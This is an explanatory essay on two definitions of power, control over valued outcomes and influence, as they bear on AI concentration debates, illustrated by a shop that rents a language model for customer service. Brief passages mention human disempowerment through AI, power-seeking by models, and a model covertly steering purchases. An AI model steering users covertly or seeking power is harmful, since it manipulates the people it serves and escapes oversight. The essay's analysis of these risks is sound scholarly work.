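# Defining power in debates about AI concentration: control over valued outcomes and influence

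## Why does the definition of power matter in debates about AI concentration?

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) commonly discuss the risk of concentration of power, in which a few companies, governments or individuals, or AI systems themselves, end up with power that many people now share. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how far language models help users who want to shift power, surveys this literature, including accounts of how a small group could use AI to seize power and a definition of extreme concentration as acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment. The word "power" itself gets less attention. Lazar (2024) observes in *Automatic Authorities* that writers on AI often assume everyone means the same thing by it. At least two meanings are in common use, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same arrangement.

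A hypothetical online shop that sells kitchen appliances has closed its call centre and runs its customer service on a language model, a program that writes replies to written questions, which it rents from a single provider. The provider can end the contract with a month's notice, and the shop would then need most of a year to rebuild its customer service. In three years, the provider has never hinted that it might do this. Customers also ask the model which dishwasher to buy, and many buy the one it recommends.

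On the first definition, A has power over B when A controls outcomes that B values and cannot easily get elsewhere. *On power and empowerment* (Pratto, 2015) attributes much the same definition to interdependence theory, a school of social psychology that studies what people need from one another. By this definition, the provider has had power over the shop for three years. It has very little power over the shop's customers, because they can read a review or buy from someone else.

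On the second definition, A has power over B when A can change what B does, thinks or wants. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the best-known version in *The Concept of Power* (1957), which covers only what B does. Lazar extends it to B's beliefs and desires. Under this definition, the most obvious place to look for power is the advice about dishwashers. The provider's right to end the contract still matters, but only to the extent that threatening to use it would get the shop to do something it otherwise wouldn't, such as pay a higher price.

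The two definitions of power describe different abilities. *Outcome control* is the ability of one actor, A, to make outcomes that another actor, B, values better or worse. A has this ability even if A never uses it or B never changes its behaviour. Outcome control is power over B only when B also depends on A. *Dependence* is how much B would lose if A withheld something and B turned to its best alternative. *Influence* is A's ability to change B's actions, beliefs or preferences in a direction A intends.

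Researchers often conflate outcome control and influence. Bettache, Travaglino and Beattie (2025), in *Redefining power in social psychology*, report that the dominant definition of power in their field is asymmetric control over valued resources, which they describe as a capacity to influence others by controlling outcomes those others value. This definition treats outcome control as the means and influence as the result, so it covers cases where the two coincide, unlike the shop example. *Social influence and external feedback control in humans* (2024) likewise notes that "power" and "influence" are sometimes used as synonyms, although some influence involves no power.

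### Some distinctions

Both definitions describe *power over*, a relation between actors. *Power to* is an actor's ability to bring outcomes about. The same event can increase an actor's *power to* and put it under someone else's power. The shop gained the power to answer thousands of questions overnight when it rented the model, but the same contract gave the provider power over the shop. Lazar holds that AI increases *power to* very unevenly, mostly for people who already have advantages, though he allows that language models might help those who cannot now afford professional advice. He regards this as a matter of fair distribution and treats *power over* separately because it raises its own questions.

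Philosophers disagree about how "power over" relates to "power to". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), some theorists treat power over as one kind of power to, namely the capacity to impose one's will on others, while others think the two concepts are too different to fit in a single account. In the AI debate, the distinction matters for the word *disempowerment*, which means an actor's loss of the ability to secure outcomes it values, and so a loss of power to. Some authors use the word more narrowly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent human disempowerment as humanity's permanent loss of meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization, and of any realistic way to restore it. The paper adds that this could happen through gradual delegation while people remained prosperous.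 By that definition, people could become disempowered even if no company or ruler had tried to gain power over them.

Having power also differs from using it. In *The Bases of Social Power*, the psychologists French and Raven (1959) wrote that influence is "kinetic power, just as power is potential influence". They measured an actor's power by the most influence it could have, and noted that actors often use less. The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* that A's power over B exists before A demands anything, but becomes visible only when A demands something that B would rather not do.

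Some theorists have objected to counting unused capacities as power. In 1974, Steven Lukes, whose work shaped much of the later debate, argued against defining power as "power to" because that definition hides the conflict between the people involved. By 2005, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defined power as a potential that may never be realized. The encyclopedia's entry on domination (2018) lists as a related open question whether an actor can dominate others merely by having power of a certain structure or must also use or abuse it.

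Both definitions cover unused power as well as power being exercised. A provider that cuts off the shop exercises outcome control, and a provider that could retrain its model to favour one brand of dishwasher, but has not, has unused influence. In the shop's case, the outcome control happens to be unused while the advice is having an effect, so a list of past incidents would include the influence but not the outcome control.

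Describing the size of someone's power requires two more terms. *Scope* is which of B's actions or outcomes A can affect, and *domain* is how many actors A can affect. Lazar adds *degree*, meaning how large and robust the effects are. The provider has a high degree of power over the shop, but the shop is only one firm. The model's advice has a slight effect on one purchase by any single customer, but there may be hundreds of thousands of customers. Small effects can matter a great deal in total. Lazar imagines an evenly divided electorate in which someone can shift each voter by a fraction of a per cent, which could be enough to decide the result.

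Dahl doubted that anyone could weigh these dimensions against each other. As a professor, he could almost always get ten students to sit an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town. The New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. Dahl thought it would be arbitrary to say which of them had more power without some reason to treat the two relations as comparable. Calling a particular AI company the most powerful in the world raises the same difficulty, as does any single score, such as the proposed AI Power Disparity Index.

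The last question is whose power it is. The *operator* of an AI system is the company, state or person that decides how to train it, offer it or withdraw it. In the example, two companies share that role. The provider trains the model and can withdraw it, while the shop decides how to offer it and writes its instructions. If the shop instructs the model to push the shop's own brand, the shop has influence over its customers through a system that another company built. If nobody gave such an instruction and the model favours one brand because of an accident in its training data, customers still buy differently, but no company intended to steer them towards that brand, so either the system counts as an actor in its own right or nobody exercised influence.

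Lazar offers a rough test for such cases. A probably has power over B when A can make a substantial difference to B's life, could have acted differently, and is not under anyone else's effective control. A program that only applies rules written in advance fails the test, and the power belongs to whoever installed it. A system that learned its own rules, and works too fast and on too large a scale for its makers to control effectively, may pass. Lazar thinks conversational systems such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clearly exercise power over their users, though he says this implies nothing about consciousness or moral agency. Whether the shop's model passes depends on what "effective control" means. The provider can withdraw the model, but nobody there reads each answer before it goes out.

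*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) counts AI as a fourth centre of power beside states, enterprises and the people. It argues that AI could in principle wield every kind of power the other three have, but that at present it mainly affects what people accept as fact and how they interpret it. Because these are effects on belief, the claim about the present is a claim about influence. *PowerBench*, by contrast, measures only how much a model helps a user who wants to shift power. It excludes power-seeking by models and the concentration that might result. A finding about an AI system, its operator or its user does not apply to the other two without further argument.

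### Resources are evidence of power

Much of the evidence that writers cite for concentration of power is evidence about who owns what. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, is typical. Under the heading of power concentration it lists the advantages that companies draw from data and computing capacity, and a cloud market that has consolidated around a few providers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, measures concentration at every layer of the chain on one comparable index, and finds that it rises as one moves upstream from the models towards the inputs they need. *Concentration* in this sense is the degree to which few actors hold a resource or a power. (Lazar uses the same word for how many people one actor has power over, which is domain.)

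A concentrated resource need not give its holder power over a given actor. For example, one model provider might serve 60 per cent of a country's online shops, any of which could move to an equally good rival in an afternoon. Another might serve only 5 per cent, but its customers have built their stock systems and records around its model and would lose a season's sales if it withdrew. Under the first definition, control over valued outcomes, the smaller provider has more power over each of its customers than the larger one does. Market share still matters, because if the large provider withdrew from all its customers at once, rivals that could take on any one shop might lack the capacity for most of them. Market share also suggests how many people read what the provider's models write, which is relevant to influence, but it doesn't show whether those people take the advice.

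Chip counts have similar gaps. The number of advanced chips in a company's data centres gives a rough idea of how much the company could compute, but not of who would suffer if it stopped, who else could supply the same service, or who could stop the company. Emerson warned that an actor who dominates one party is often subservient to another, and concluded that saying somebody "has power" is empty until one says over whom. The shop's provider may rent its machines from a cloud company that buys chips from a single designer. Revenue can also mislead. *Artificial Intelligence* points out that, far upstream, power may lie with a country that has a near-monopoly over refining and exercises that power through export licences rather than prices.

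Political scientists faced this problem long before AI. Holsti, in *The Concept of Power in the Study of International Relations*, objected to using "power" to mean a country's armed forces, because this describes the country's military capability but not how much influence it has. Dahl called the resources an actor can draw on the *base* of its power. He thought studying bases was indispensable, but he described a base as inert because the actor must exploit it somehow to change anyone else's behaviour. Strictly, comparing two actors' bases compares their power only to the extent that we can infer from it what responses each can get from others. Defining power as control over valued outcomes also requires an inference, but from what one actor owns to what another would lose without it.

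Some of these inferences are plausible. The same supply-chain study cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that a firm with market power has the means and good reason to seek political power, and that the two kinds of power then strengthen each other. *The AI Risk Spectrum* suggests that power could also come from dependence, if people come to need AI systems controlled by a handful of corporations to take part in society. Both claims start from market share and propose a mechanism, which needs evidence beyond the market share itself.

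The philosopher Iris Marion Young objected to treating power as a stock of goods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, she argued that power is a relation that exists only in action, and that people who treat it as a stock tend to equate domination with a few people holding most of the power. She thought this was wrong for societies such as the United States, where power is widely dispersed but domination still exists. If she is right, a low score on a concentration index would be weak evidence that domination is absent.

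### What turns on the choice

The definition of power determines who counts as powerful. If power is control over valued outcomes, someone investigating the online shop would start with the provider and work back through the companies and states the provider depends on. If power is influence, they would look for whoever shapes the recommendations, such as the provider's engineers, the shop's managers, and perhaps a manufacturer that pays to have its dishwashers mentioned. Some names would appear on both lists, but a chip maker might appear only on the first and the manufacturer only on the second.

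Dependence and influence are also measured differently. To estimate dependence, an investigator would find out how long the shop would need to change providers, how much worse the next-best model is, and what the shop would lose in the meantime. The investigator would also consider how much the provider needs the shop since, as Pratto notes, two parties who need each other equally should both lack the upper hand. A provider that earned half its income from this one shop would be in a weak position to threaten it. Dependence can be estimated even if the provider has never cut anyone off. To estimate influence, the investigator would compare what similar customers buy when the model makes a recommendation with what they buy when it makes none. To attribute the difference to someone's influence, the investigator must also find out whether anyone intended it.

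The two definitions also call for different remedies. Emerson's theory implies that a weaker party can reduce the other's power by wanting less of what the other supplies or by finding other sources of it. For the shop, finding other sources means keeping a rival provider available and ensuring *portability*, the practical ability to move records, instructions and customised software from one provider to the next. Worries about influence call instead for limits on persuasion, such as a ban on paid recommendations that the model does not disclose, or tests for hidden favouritism before a model goes on sale. A shop that can change providers in an afternoon depends little on any one of them, but its customers will still take advice from whichever model it uses next. A strict rule against steering customers would protect them, but the provider could still end the shop's contract at a month's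 notice.

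## What is power if it means control over outcomes that others value?

The first definition of power comes largely from *The Social Psychology of Groups* (1959), in which the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley set out interdependence theory. They studied couples, friends and small groups, and asked how far each person's rewards and costs depend on what the other does. They fully formalized the theory in *Interpersonal Relations* (1978). Machia writes in *Interdependence, Interaction, and Close Relationships* that its core has not changed since 1959. The theory's arithmetic of rewards and costs can also describe parties that are not people, such as a firm and the company that supplies its AI.

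### The outcome matrix

Thibaut and Kelley borrowed their main tool, the outcome matrix, from game theory. It is a table that lists one party's options as rows and the other's as columns. Each cell holds two numbers, one for each party, that measure how good the result is for them.

Suppose the online shop has not yet closed its call centre. It can adopt the provider's model for all its customer service, or keep its own system, in which staff answer questions and use the model only to look things up. The provider can serve the shop properly or degrade the service, for instance by moving the shop to a slower and less accurate version of the model. The matrix below uses invented numbers, with the shop's outcome first in each cell and the provider's second.

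| | Provider serves | Provider degrades |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop adopts** | 8, 5 | 2, 4 |
| **Shop keeps own system** | 6, 5 | 4, 3 |

The theory splits the variation in the shop's outcomes into three parts. One is the shop's control over its own outcomes, which is the difference its choice makes on average. Adopting gives the shop 8 or 2, an average of 5. Keeping its own system gives it 6 or 4, which also averages 5, so this control is zero. Whether the shop does better by adopting depends entirely on what the provider does.

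*Fate control* is the difference that the provider's choice makes to the shop, averaged over the shop's options. The shop gets an average of 7 when the provider serves and 3 when it degrades, so the provider's fate control is 4. The shop cannot escape this effect by switching between its two options.

*Behaviour control* is the part that depends on the combination of the two choices. Adopting is better than keeping by 2 if the provider serves, and worse by 2 if it degrades. The provider's behaviour control is half the distance between +2 and −2, which is 2. By changing its own conduct, the provider can change which option is better for the shop, and so give the shop a reason to switch.

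The shop has much less control over the provider than the provider has over it. The provider averages 4.5 when the shop adopts and 4 when it doesn't, which gives the shop fate control of 0.5. The shop also has behaviour control of 0.5, but this is too small to change the provider's choice, because the provider does better by serving whether or not the shop adopts.

Fate control is easy to mistake for control over what someone does. Simpson, Farrell and colleagues (2015), in *Power and Social Influence in Relationships*, illustrate it with a couple, Mary and Richard. In the matrix, Mary's fate control means that whether Richard's evening goes well or badly depends on her, whichever activity he picks. But they also write that because Mary has fate control over Richard, he will probably end up seeing the film she wants to see with her, which is a claim about his behaviour.

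An actor can, however, convert fate control into control over behaviour, as Thibaut and Kelley pointed out, by making its own action depend on the other's. Suppose the provider announces that it will serve the shop if the shop adopts and degrade the service otherwise. The shop then gets 8 if it adopts and 4 if it doesn't. If the provider wanted the shop to keep its call centre, it could announce the reverse, and the shop would get 6 for keeping it and 2 for adopting. In both cases the shop gains 4 by doing as the provider wishes. If the announcement changes what the shop does, the provider has turned outcome control into influence.

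The shop might not believe the announcement, because if it kept its call centre and the provider carried out the threat, the provider would get 3 when it could have had 5. Kelley and Thibaut also allowed that people don't always act on these numbers. Someone might care about the other party's outcomes as well as their own, or give up a gain now for the sake of future dealings. A matrix of what each party stands to get therefore describes their control over each other, but predicting what they will do also requires knowing their motives.

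### Outside options

So far we have assumed that the shop cannot leave. Thibaut and Kelley account for the option of leaving with two standards of comparison, which Dunbar (2015) summarizes in *A Review of Theoretical Approaches to Interpersonal Power*. The *comparison level* is the quality of outcome a party has come to expect, and it determines how satisfied they are. The *comparison level for alternatives* is the worst outcome they would accept, given what they could get elsewhere, and it determines how dependent they are. It corresponds to what economists call the *outside option*, the best outcome an actor can get by leaving the relation.

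Complaints from customers are poor evidence of how much power a provider has over them, because a dissatisfied customer may depend on the provider more than a satisfied one does. A shop that gets 8 from its provider, and knows that its competitors get 9 from theirs, may complain all year, but it will stay if it could get only 5 elsewhere. Another shop might be delighted with its 8 but depend less on its provider, because it could get 7 from a rival.

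The outside option also limits what the provider can take from the shop. When the provider serves, the shop does best by adopting the model and gets 8. When the provider degrades the service, a shop that had committed itself to the model would get 2, but one that responds as well as it can goes back to its call centre and gets 4, so the provider can take at most 4 from it. If the shop could get 5 by leaving the provider altogether, it would leave rather than accept 4, and could lose at most 3. It could lose only 1 if its outside option were worth 7, and nothing if it were worth 8.

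The provider's fate control is 4 in all these cases because the matrix is the same. The provider's power over the shop shrinks only because the shop depends on it less.

This also means an actor can gain power without offering anything better. Simpson and colleagues draw several strategies from the theory, including improving one's own alternatives, running down the other party's alternatives, and undermining the other party's confidence. A provider could similarly persuade the shop that rival models are unreliable. If the shop believed this and was wrong, it would still have its outside option but wouldn't use it. Influence over the shop's beliefs would then produce the same compliance as real dependence.

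Most of the evidence for these ideas comes from couples. In the 1930s the sociologist Willard Waller proposed the "principle of least interest", which holds that whoever cares less about continuing a relationship can dominate it. Dunbar reports that later research has largely supported him. She also describes a study of 120 dating couples that linked greater power to better alternatives and lower commitment, as Waller would have expected, but also to lower satisfaction.

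### Emerson's power-dependence theory

Emerson built his theory of power on dependence alone. He held that B depends more on A when B has more "motivational investment" in goals that A can help or hinder, and less when those goals are more available without A, allowing for the difficulty and expense of reaching them that way. He compared these variables to demand and supply, but gave no formula for combining them because he thought experiments should settle it.

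His central premise is that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. In his notation,

*P*<sub>AB</sub> = *D*<sub>BA</sub>.

Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. He therefore treated power as potential influence, and he thought it came from B's dependence on A. In the shop example, dependence lets the provider raise its fee. Suppose the shop gets 8 from good service and its outside option is worth 5. If a fee increase costs the shop 2, it still gets 6 and should pay. If the increase costs it 4, it gets only 4 and should leave. The provider can overcome resistance to an increase that costs the shop up to 3, which is also what the shop would lose if the provider withheld good service.

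The equation holds in this example because the shop knows what its alternatives are worth and believes the provider would act on a threat. A shop that overestimated the cost of moving would give in to larger demands than its dependence justified.

The demands can be unrelated to what created the dependence. In Emerson's example, one person depends on another for love and respect, and the other draws them into crime. Likewise, a shop that depends on a provider for customer service might hand over its sales records if the provider demanded them. Emerson deliberately left the scope of power open for this reason. He thought people who object that power stays within certain channels are thinking of legitimate power, which he tried to explain separately.

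B's stake in the goal matters as much as B's alternatives. Overbeck (2010), in *Concepts and Historical Perspectives on Power*, describes an assistant professor who regards academic work as just a job and cares mainly about his painting. His senior colleagues decide whether he gets tenure, a permanent post, but this gives them little power over him. Overbeck uses the case to illustrate Simon and Oakes's argument that theories of dependence don't explain why people value some resources and not others. Emerson's theory correctly implies that the painter depends little on his colleagues because he has a small stake in tenure, but it doesn't explain why he prefers painting.

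Emerson suggested one way people come to value things. He asked whether society ranks physicists above plumbers because physicists contribute more or because they are harder to replace, and he thought scarcity was decisive. If so, stakes and alternatives are not fully independent. People who have had trouble finding something may come to value it more. Their dependence then rises with both the higher stakes and the lack of alternatives.

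### The difference in dependence and the total

Dependence is usually mutual. Suppose the provider gets 5 from the shop and could get 4 by selling the same computing capacity to another customer. Its dependence on the shop is then 1. The shop, whose outside option is worth 5, has a dependence of 3 on the provider. This is *asymmetric dependence*, in which B depends on A more than A depends on B.

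Emerson calculated two quantities from such a pair of numbers. The *power advantage* is the difference between them, here 2 in the provider's favour. The *cohesion* of the relation is their average, which here is also 2. Two companies whose dependence on each other was 10 and 8 would have the same difference but an average of 9. Each could do the other far more harm than the shop and its provider could do to each other.

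Two parties who depend on each other equally still have power over each other. Emerson contrasted a pair of casual friends with Leopold and Loeb, two students in Chicago who committed a murder together in 1924. Both relationships could be balanced, but in the second each man had profound control over the other. Measuring only the difference between each person's power and the other's would give both pairs a score of zero. The same problem arises with states that could each cripple the other's economy.

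The difference in power between partners and their total power also seem to affect how they behave. Dunbar reports that partners who depend on each other equally have more stable relationships with less potential for exploitation, while one-sided dependence is associated with suspicion, insecurity and abuse of power. In *Commitment in exchange relations*, Lawler and Yoon treat equality of power and total power as separate variables. They predict that each encourages exchanges that feel good and make the parties see themselves as a unit. They tested for the resulting commitment in three laboratory experiments by observing whether people stayed with a partner despite attractive alternatives, gave token gifts and joined in new ventures.

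If people stay despite attractive alternatives, an estimate based on their outside options will understate how firmly a relationship holds them. A shop whose staff have worked well with a provider's engineers for years might ignore a better offer. Staying would make the shop look more dependent than it is, but the provider might still be able to ask a lot of it.

### Four ways to restore the balance

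Emerson thought unbalanced relations were unstable. An actor with a power advantage tends to use it, which gives the weaker party a reason to change the relationship. Two variables determine each party's dependence, so there are four possible changes. The shop could want less of what the provider offers or find it elsewhere, as the previous section described. It could also make the provider want more from the shop, or deprive the provider of other customers.

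The table below applies each of these to the shop, assuming nothing else changes. At the start, good service is worth 8 to the shop, and the shop's outside option is worth 5. The shop's business is worth 5 to the provider, whose outside option is worth 4.

| Balancing operation | What changes | Shop's dependence | Provider's dependence | Difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
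| Withdrawal | Good service is worth 6 to the shop, down from 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| New alternatives | The shop's outside option rises from 5 to 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Giving status | The shop's custom is worth 7 to the provider, up from 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Coalition | The provider's outside option falls from 4 to 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

All four responses remove the provider's advantage, but they leave the shop in different positions. If the shop withdraws or finds a new supplier, it has little to lose from a breakdown in its relationship with the provider. The other two responses leave it as exposed as before, but protect it because the provider would now suffer equally from a breakdown.

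Emerson observed that people often value prestige highly, while those who grant it give up little. For example, the shop might let the provider present it to other retailers as a model customer. If the provider came to rely on that publicity, it would be more reluctant to lose the shop.

Emerson's main historical example of a coalition is organized labour, in which workers whom an employer could easily replace one at a time begin to act as a single party. A group of shops could similarly negotiate with the provider together, so that it could no longer replace one of them with another. This would create a new actor able to make demands of the provider, whereas each shop finding its own second supplier would only make the provider less powerful.

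Emerson also used coalitions to explain the limits of authority, which in his account depend on whom the other members of the group would support. A dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean told the lecturer to polish the dean's car, they would side with the lecturer.

A weaker party can also adapt without becoming less dependent, by changing its values or methods so that meeting the stronger party's demands hurts less. Emerson called this *cost reduction*. A shop that at first resented sharing its sales records with the provider might come to see this as normal business, but it would be just as vulnerable to the provider's next demand. An observer who looked only for conflict could mistake the shop's adjustment for a loss of power by the provider.

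### Power from a position in a network

A party's alternatives depend on who deals with whom. Emerson imagined two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with. A third child, C, moves into the neighbourhood and meets A but not B. A now needs B less, while B needs A as much as before. Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate B, even if none of the children understood why.

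Karen Cook and Emerson tested a version of this prediction in *Power, Equity and Commitment in Exchange Networks* (1978). They put participants into four-person networks, in which each person tried to earn money by negotiating trades with the others. Every position in the balanced networks offered equally good alternatives, while one position in the unbalanced networks offered better alternatives than the rest. The participants did not know which position they held or how much power it gave them.

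Those in the favoured position gained an advantage anyway. Cook and Emerson concluded that power belonged to the position and appeared in the behaviour of whoever occupied it, even if that person didn't know they had it. They also found that people with an advantage used it less once they learned how unequal the earnings were. Commitments between partners limited the use of power too, because people who keep returning to the same partner don't make full use of their alternatives.

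People can exploit an advantage they don't know about by responding to the offers they receive. Theories of exchange networks assume that people who are regularly included in trades ask for more next time, and that people who are left out ask for less. *Actors' responses to outcomes in exchange networks* tests this assumption with experimental data from five networks. Participants generally behaved as the theories assume, but inclusion and exclusion did not affect them equally strongly, and their responses depended on their experience and the type of network.

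The favoured participants intended to get good terms in each trade, but they had no plan to take advantage of their place in the network and did not know that they could. A provider might gain power over its customers in the same way. Its sales staff could find that customers accept a price rise, and try a larger one the next year, without anyone in the company considering how few alternatives those customers have.

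The terms of exchange also matter. *Power in Negotiated and Reciprocal Exchange* notes that earlier research focused on negotiated exchanges with binding agreements. In reciprocal exchanges, people do things for each other without first agreeing on what they will get in return. The paper predicts that people use power less in reciprocal exchanges, and its experiment supports the general reasoning but only some of the specific predictions. The shop's contract is a negotiated exchange, like those in the earlier experiments. But unlike the shop, participants who trade for an hour in a laboratory don't have to rebuild their records or retrain their staff when they change partners.

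In 1962, Emerson reported evidence from two experiments on groups. Members conformed more when they had a greater stake in the group, and less when other groups would accept them. Both results fit his claim that depending on others gives them power, with conformity taken as the sign that the group had used that power.

### How outcome control became the usual definition in social psychology

In 2010, Overbeck described outcome control as the most common definition of power in her field. She traced it to two works from 1959. Thibaut and Kelley contributed the idea of fate control, and French and Raven listed resources that can give one person power over another, including rewards, punishments and expertise. Emerson thought his concept of dependence covered most, if not all, of French and Raven's list, since each resource gives one person something that another wants to obtain or avoid.

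Dépret and Fiske examined outcome control in a 1993 study of how power, and especially the lack of it, affects the way people think about one another. Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson made it part of a broader theory in 2003. In Simpson and colleagues' summary of that theory, power is a relative capacity to change another person's state by giving or withholding resources, or by punishing. The resources give power only if the other person needs them. Keltner and colleagues used this definition to predict how power affects emotion, attention and behaviour. For example, they expected powerful people to pay more attention to rewards and people without power to be more alert to threats.

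*Social Power*, a 2007 chapter by Fiske and Berdahl, defines power as relative control over another person's valued outcomes. But *Power Basis Theory* (Pratto, Lee and colleagues, 2011) cites the chapter as an example of defining power as the potential to influence others. Bettache and colleagues' account of the field combines the two definitions in the same way.

Other researchers have preferred different definitions. Brauer and Bourhis (2006), in *Social power*, report that scholars of relations between groups favoured Jones's 1972 definition of power as a group's control over its own fate and the fate of other groups. This definition includes a form of "power to", since a group could gain power by becoming self-sufficient without gaining any control over its neighbours. In a review of work on communication between people, Dunbar finds that scholars from diverse fields converge on defining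 power as the ability to produce intended effects, especially on another person's behaviour. Outcome control is therefore the usual definition in one discipline, and there is no single scientific definition of power that writers on AI could simply adopt.

Outcome control was a practical definition of power for social psychologists because it is easy to create in a laboratory. An experimenter can let one participant decide another's bonus and then observe how both behave. Overbeck points out that such studies have tended to make the dependence completely one-sided, although in many organizations managers' pay depends on how well their subordinates perform. Findings about people who hold all the power may not apply to a provider that would lose a tenth of its income if one customer left.

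The theorists who defined power as control over outcomes also distinguished it from actual influence. Overbeck, citing Dépret and Fiske, gives several reasons. Power is a potential that its holder may never use, and it has consequences for the other person beyond controlling them. She adds that power requires intent. This is harder to reconcile with the idea of an unused potential, unless intent is needed only to use power, not to have it.

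Separating power from influence also lets researchers test whether one leads to the other. If power meant success in changing what other people do, powerful people would have influence by definition. A researcher who measures control over outcomes separately can find that a manager who decides bonuses has no effect on how her staff work, perhaps because they don't care about the money or because she has never told them what she wants.

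## What is power if it means influence?

Sociologists have long favoured Max Weber's definition of power. Who Rules America's *Studying Power* quotes him as calling power the chance that one or more people have of realizing their will in a social action, even if other participants resist. The definition applies whether or not the others resist or change their behaviour. If the provider ends the shop's contract over the shop's protests, it has carried out its will without getting the shop to do anything. Weber's definition therefore covers some control over outcomes as well as influence.

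Dahl's 1957 definition is narrower. It equates A's power over B with how far A can get B to act differently from how B would have acted anyway. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding drivers to keep to the right. He has no power over them in this example, because they would keep to the right anyway. A policeman who gets traffic to turn at a junction where most of it normally goes straight on does have power over the drivers, because he changes where they go.

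### Dahl's measure

Dahl turned this comparison into a formula. The amount of A's power over B, for some response *x*, is

*M* = *P*(B does *x* if A acts) − *P*(B does *x* if A does not act),

where *P* stands for probability. Suppose 20 per cent of the shop's customers buy a certain dishwasher when the model recommends nothing, and 35 per cent buy it when the model recommends it. Then *M* is 0.35 − 0.20, or 0.15. Of 1,000 customers who see the recommendation, 350 buy the machine, but about 200 of them would have bought it anyway. Counting everyone who followed the advice would more than double the estimate of its effect.

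*M* is 1 if A always gets B to do what B would never do otherwise, and 0 if A makes no difference. It can also be negative. If customers distrusted the model so much that its recommendation cut sales from 20 to 12 per cent, *M* would be −0.08. Dahl called this negative power, and gave the example of a son who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay at home and mow the lawn.

The formula does not include A's intentions. A model that favours one brand because of an accident in its training would score the same 0.15 as one the shop had told to promote that brand. Baldwin argues in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that Dahl's verbal definition does imply a purpose, because people normally "get" someone to do something deliberately.

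The amount also depends on what A does. Dahl imagined a student, Jones, with a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl asks him politely and the chance stays the same, *M* is 0. If Dahl threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, *M* is 0.98. Dahl therefore wanted any statement about power to specify its base, means, scope and amount. A US president's base might be the right to appoint judges, and his means a promise of judgeships to five senators. The scope would be the Senate's vote on overriding his veto, and the amount the change in the probability of that vote. In the shop, the base is whatever makes customers listen to the model, such as its apparent knowledge of dishwashers. The means is the recommendation, the scope is the purchase and the amount is 0.15. The proposed AI Power Disparity Index builds on dimensions of this kind.

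Dahl added that A must act before B responds, a condition that can change who counts as having power. He described a company whose president announces policies that senior staff always obey. An investigator then finds that the head of the sales department had proposed every one of those policies to the president first. An investigator might find something similar in a firm whose managers announce plans that an AI system drafted.

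### Ranking the Senate

Dahl and two colleagues, March and Nasatir, tried to apply the measure to 34 US senators who served continuously from early 1946 to late 1954. They ranked the senators separately on foreign policy and on tax and economic policy.

Ideally, they would have compared how often the Senate passed bills that a senator worked for, worked against or left alone. Suppose it passed 70 per cent of the bills he worked for, 60 per cent of those he left alone and 40 per cent of those he worked against. His support would add 10 percentage points and his opposition would take away 20, for a total of 30. Subtracting 40 from 70 gives the same total, so a researcher doesn't need the bills he left alone to calculate it.

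The researcher still has to know what the senator did before the vote, but nobody had recorded this. Dahl and his colleagues used each senator's own vote as a substitute and compared senators in pairs. For example, Senators George and Knowland were compared by how the Senate voted when they disagreed. George ranked above Knowland if the Senate was more likely to pass a bill that George favoured and Knowland opposed than one that Knowland favoured and George opposed. Senators George, Hoey and Maybank came out in the top group in both fields. Dahl thought the results roughly matched general knowledge of the Senate.

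But the substitute had a serious flaw. A senator who took no position in advance, guessed what the majority would do and voted with it would rank first. Dahl called such a senator a chameleon and pointed out that he has no power over the Senate, which in fact has power over him. Similarly, a senator who simply copied George would rank as high as George. Dahl used Hoey as a hypothetical example, though he had no evidence that Hoey did this.

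The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If a model predicts which dishwasher each customer already wants and recommends that one, customers will usually follow its advice, but the advice won't have changed what they buy. The shop can find this out by comparing them with customers who see no recommendation, provided it chooses those customers at random, as experiments on AI persuasion do. If the model instead recommends a dishwasher only to people who have been looking at it for a week, they will buy it more often than other customers even if the recommendation has no effect.

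Dahl ended his paper with an imaginary dialogue between a sceptic and a theorist. The sceptic proposes abandoning the concept of power because researchers can rarely make the observations it requires. The theorist answers that the definition at least lets researchers see what is wrong with the measures they have to use instead.

### Why people comply

Dahl's measure shows how much B's behaviour changes, but not why, which is the subject of French and Raven's 1959 essay. The essay appeared in *Studies in Social Power*, whose editor, Cartwright (1959), admits in the preface that no two investigations in the book used precisely the same definition of power. French and Raven used "base" to mean the relationship between A and B that gives A power, whereas Dahl used it to mean a resource. Their essay described five bases, and Raven added information as a sixth in 1965.

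| Base | Why B goes along with A | Does A control what B gets? | Does it matter whether A can see B comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | B thinks A can reward B | Yes | Yes |
| Coercion | B thinks A can punish B | Yes | Yes |
| Legitimacy | B thinks A has a right to decide | No | No |
| Identification ("referent power") | B wants to be like A or feels at one with A | No | No |
| Expertise | B thinks A knows more | No | No |
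| Information | B finds A's facts or reasons convincing | No | No |

Someone who controls outcomes that others value can use that control to influence them through reward or coercion. For example, the provider could offer the shop a discount for its sales records, or threaten to end the contract unless the shop hands them over.

The other bases can work without such control. A customer may buy the dishwasher that a famous cook uses, even though the cook will never hear about it. French and Raven distinguished this case from similar ones by asking who supplies the reward or punishment. A group has coercive power over someone who follows its customs for fear of ridicule, but its power comes from identification if she follows them because she enjoys being like the others, however they respond.

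When A influences B through expertise, B accepts a claim because of who makes it, as when a stranger follows a villager's directions. B must think that A knows the answer and is telling the truth. When A influences B through information, B accepts the claim because of its content. An AI model that tells a customer "buy this one" relies on expertise. If it points out that the machine she is considering is too wide for her kitchen, it relies on information, because she can check the width herself with a tape measure.

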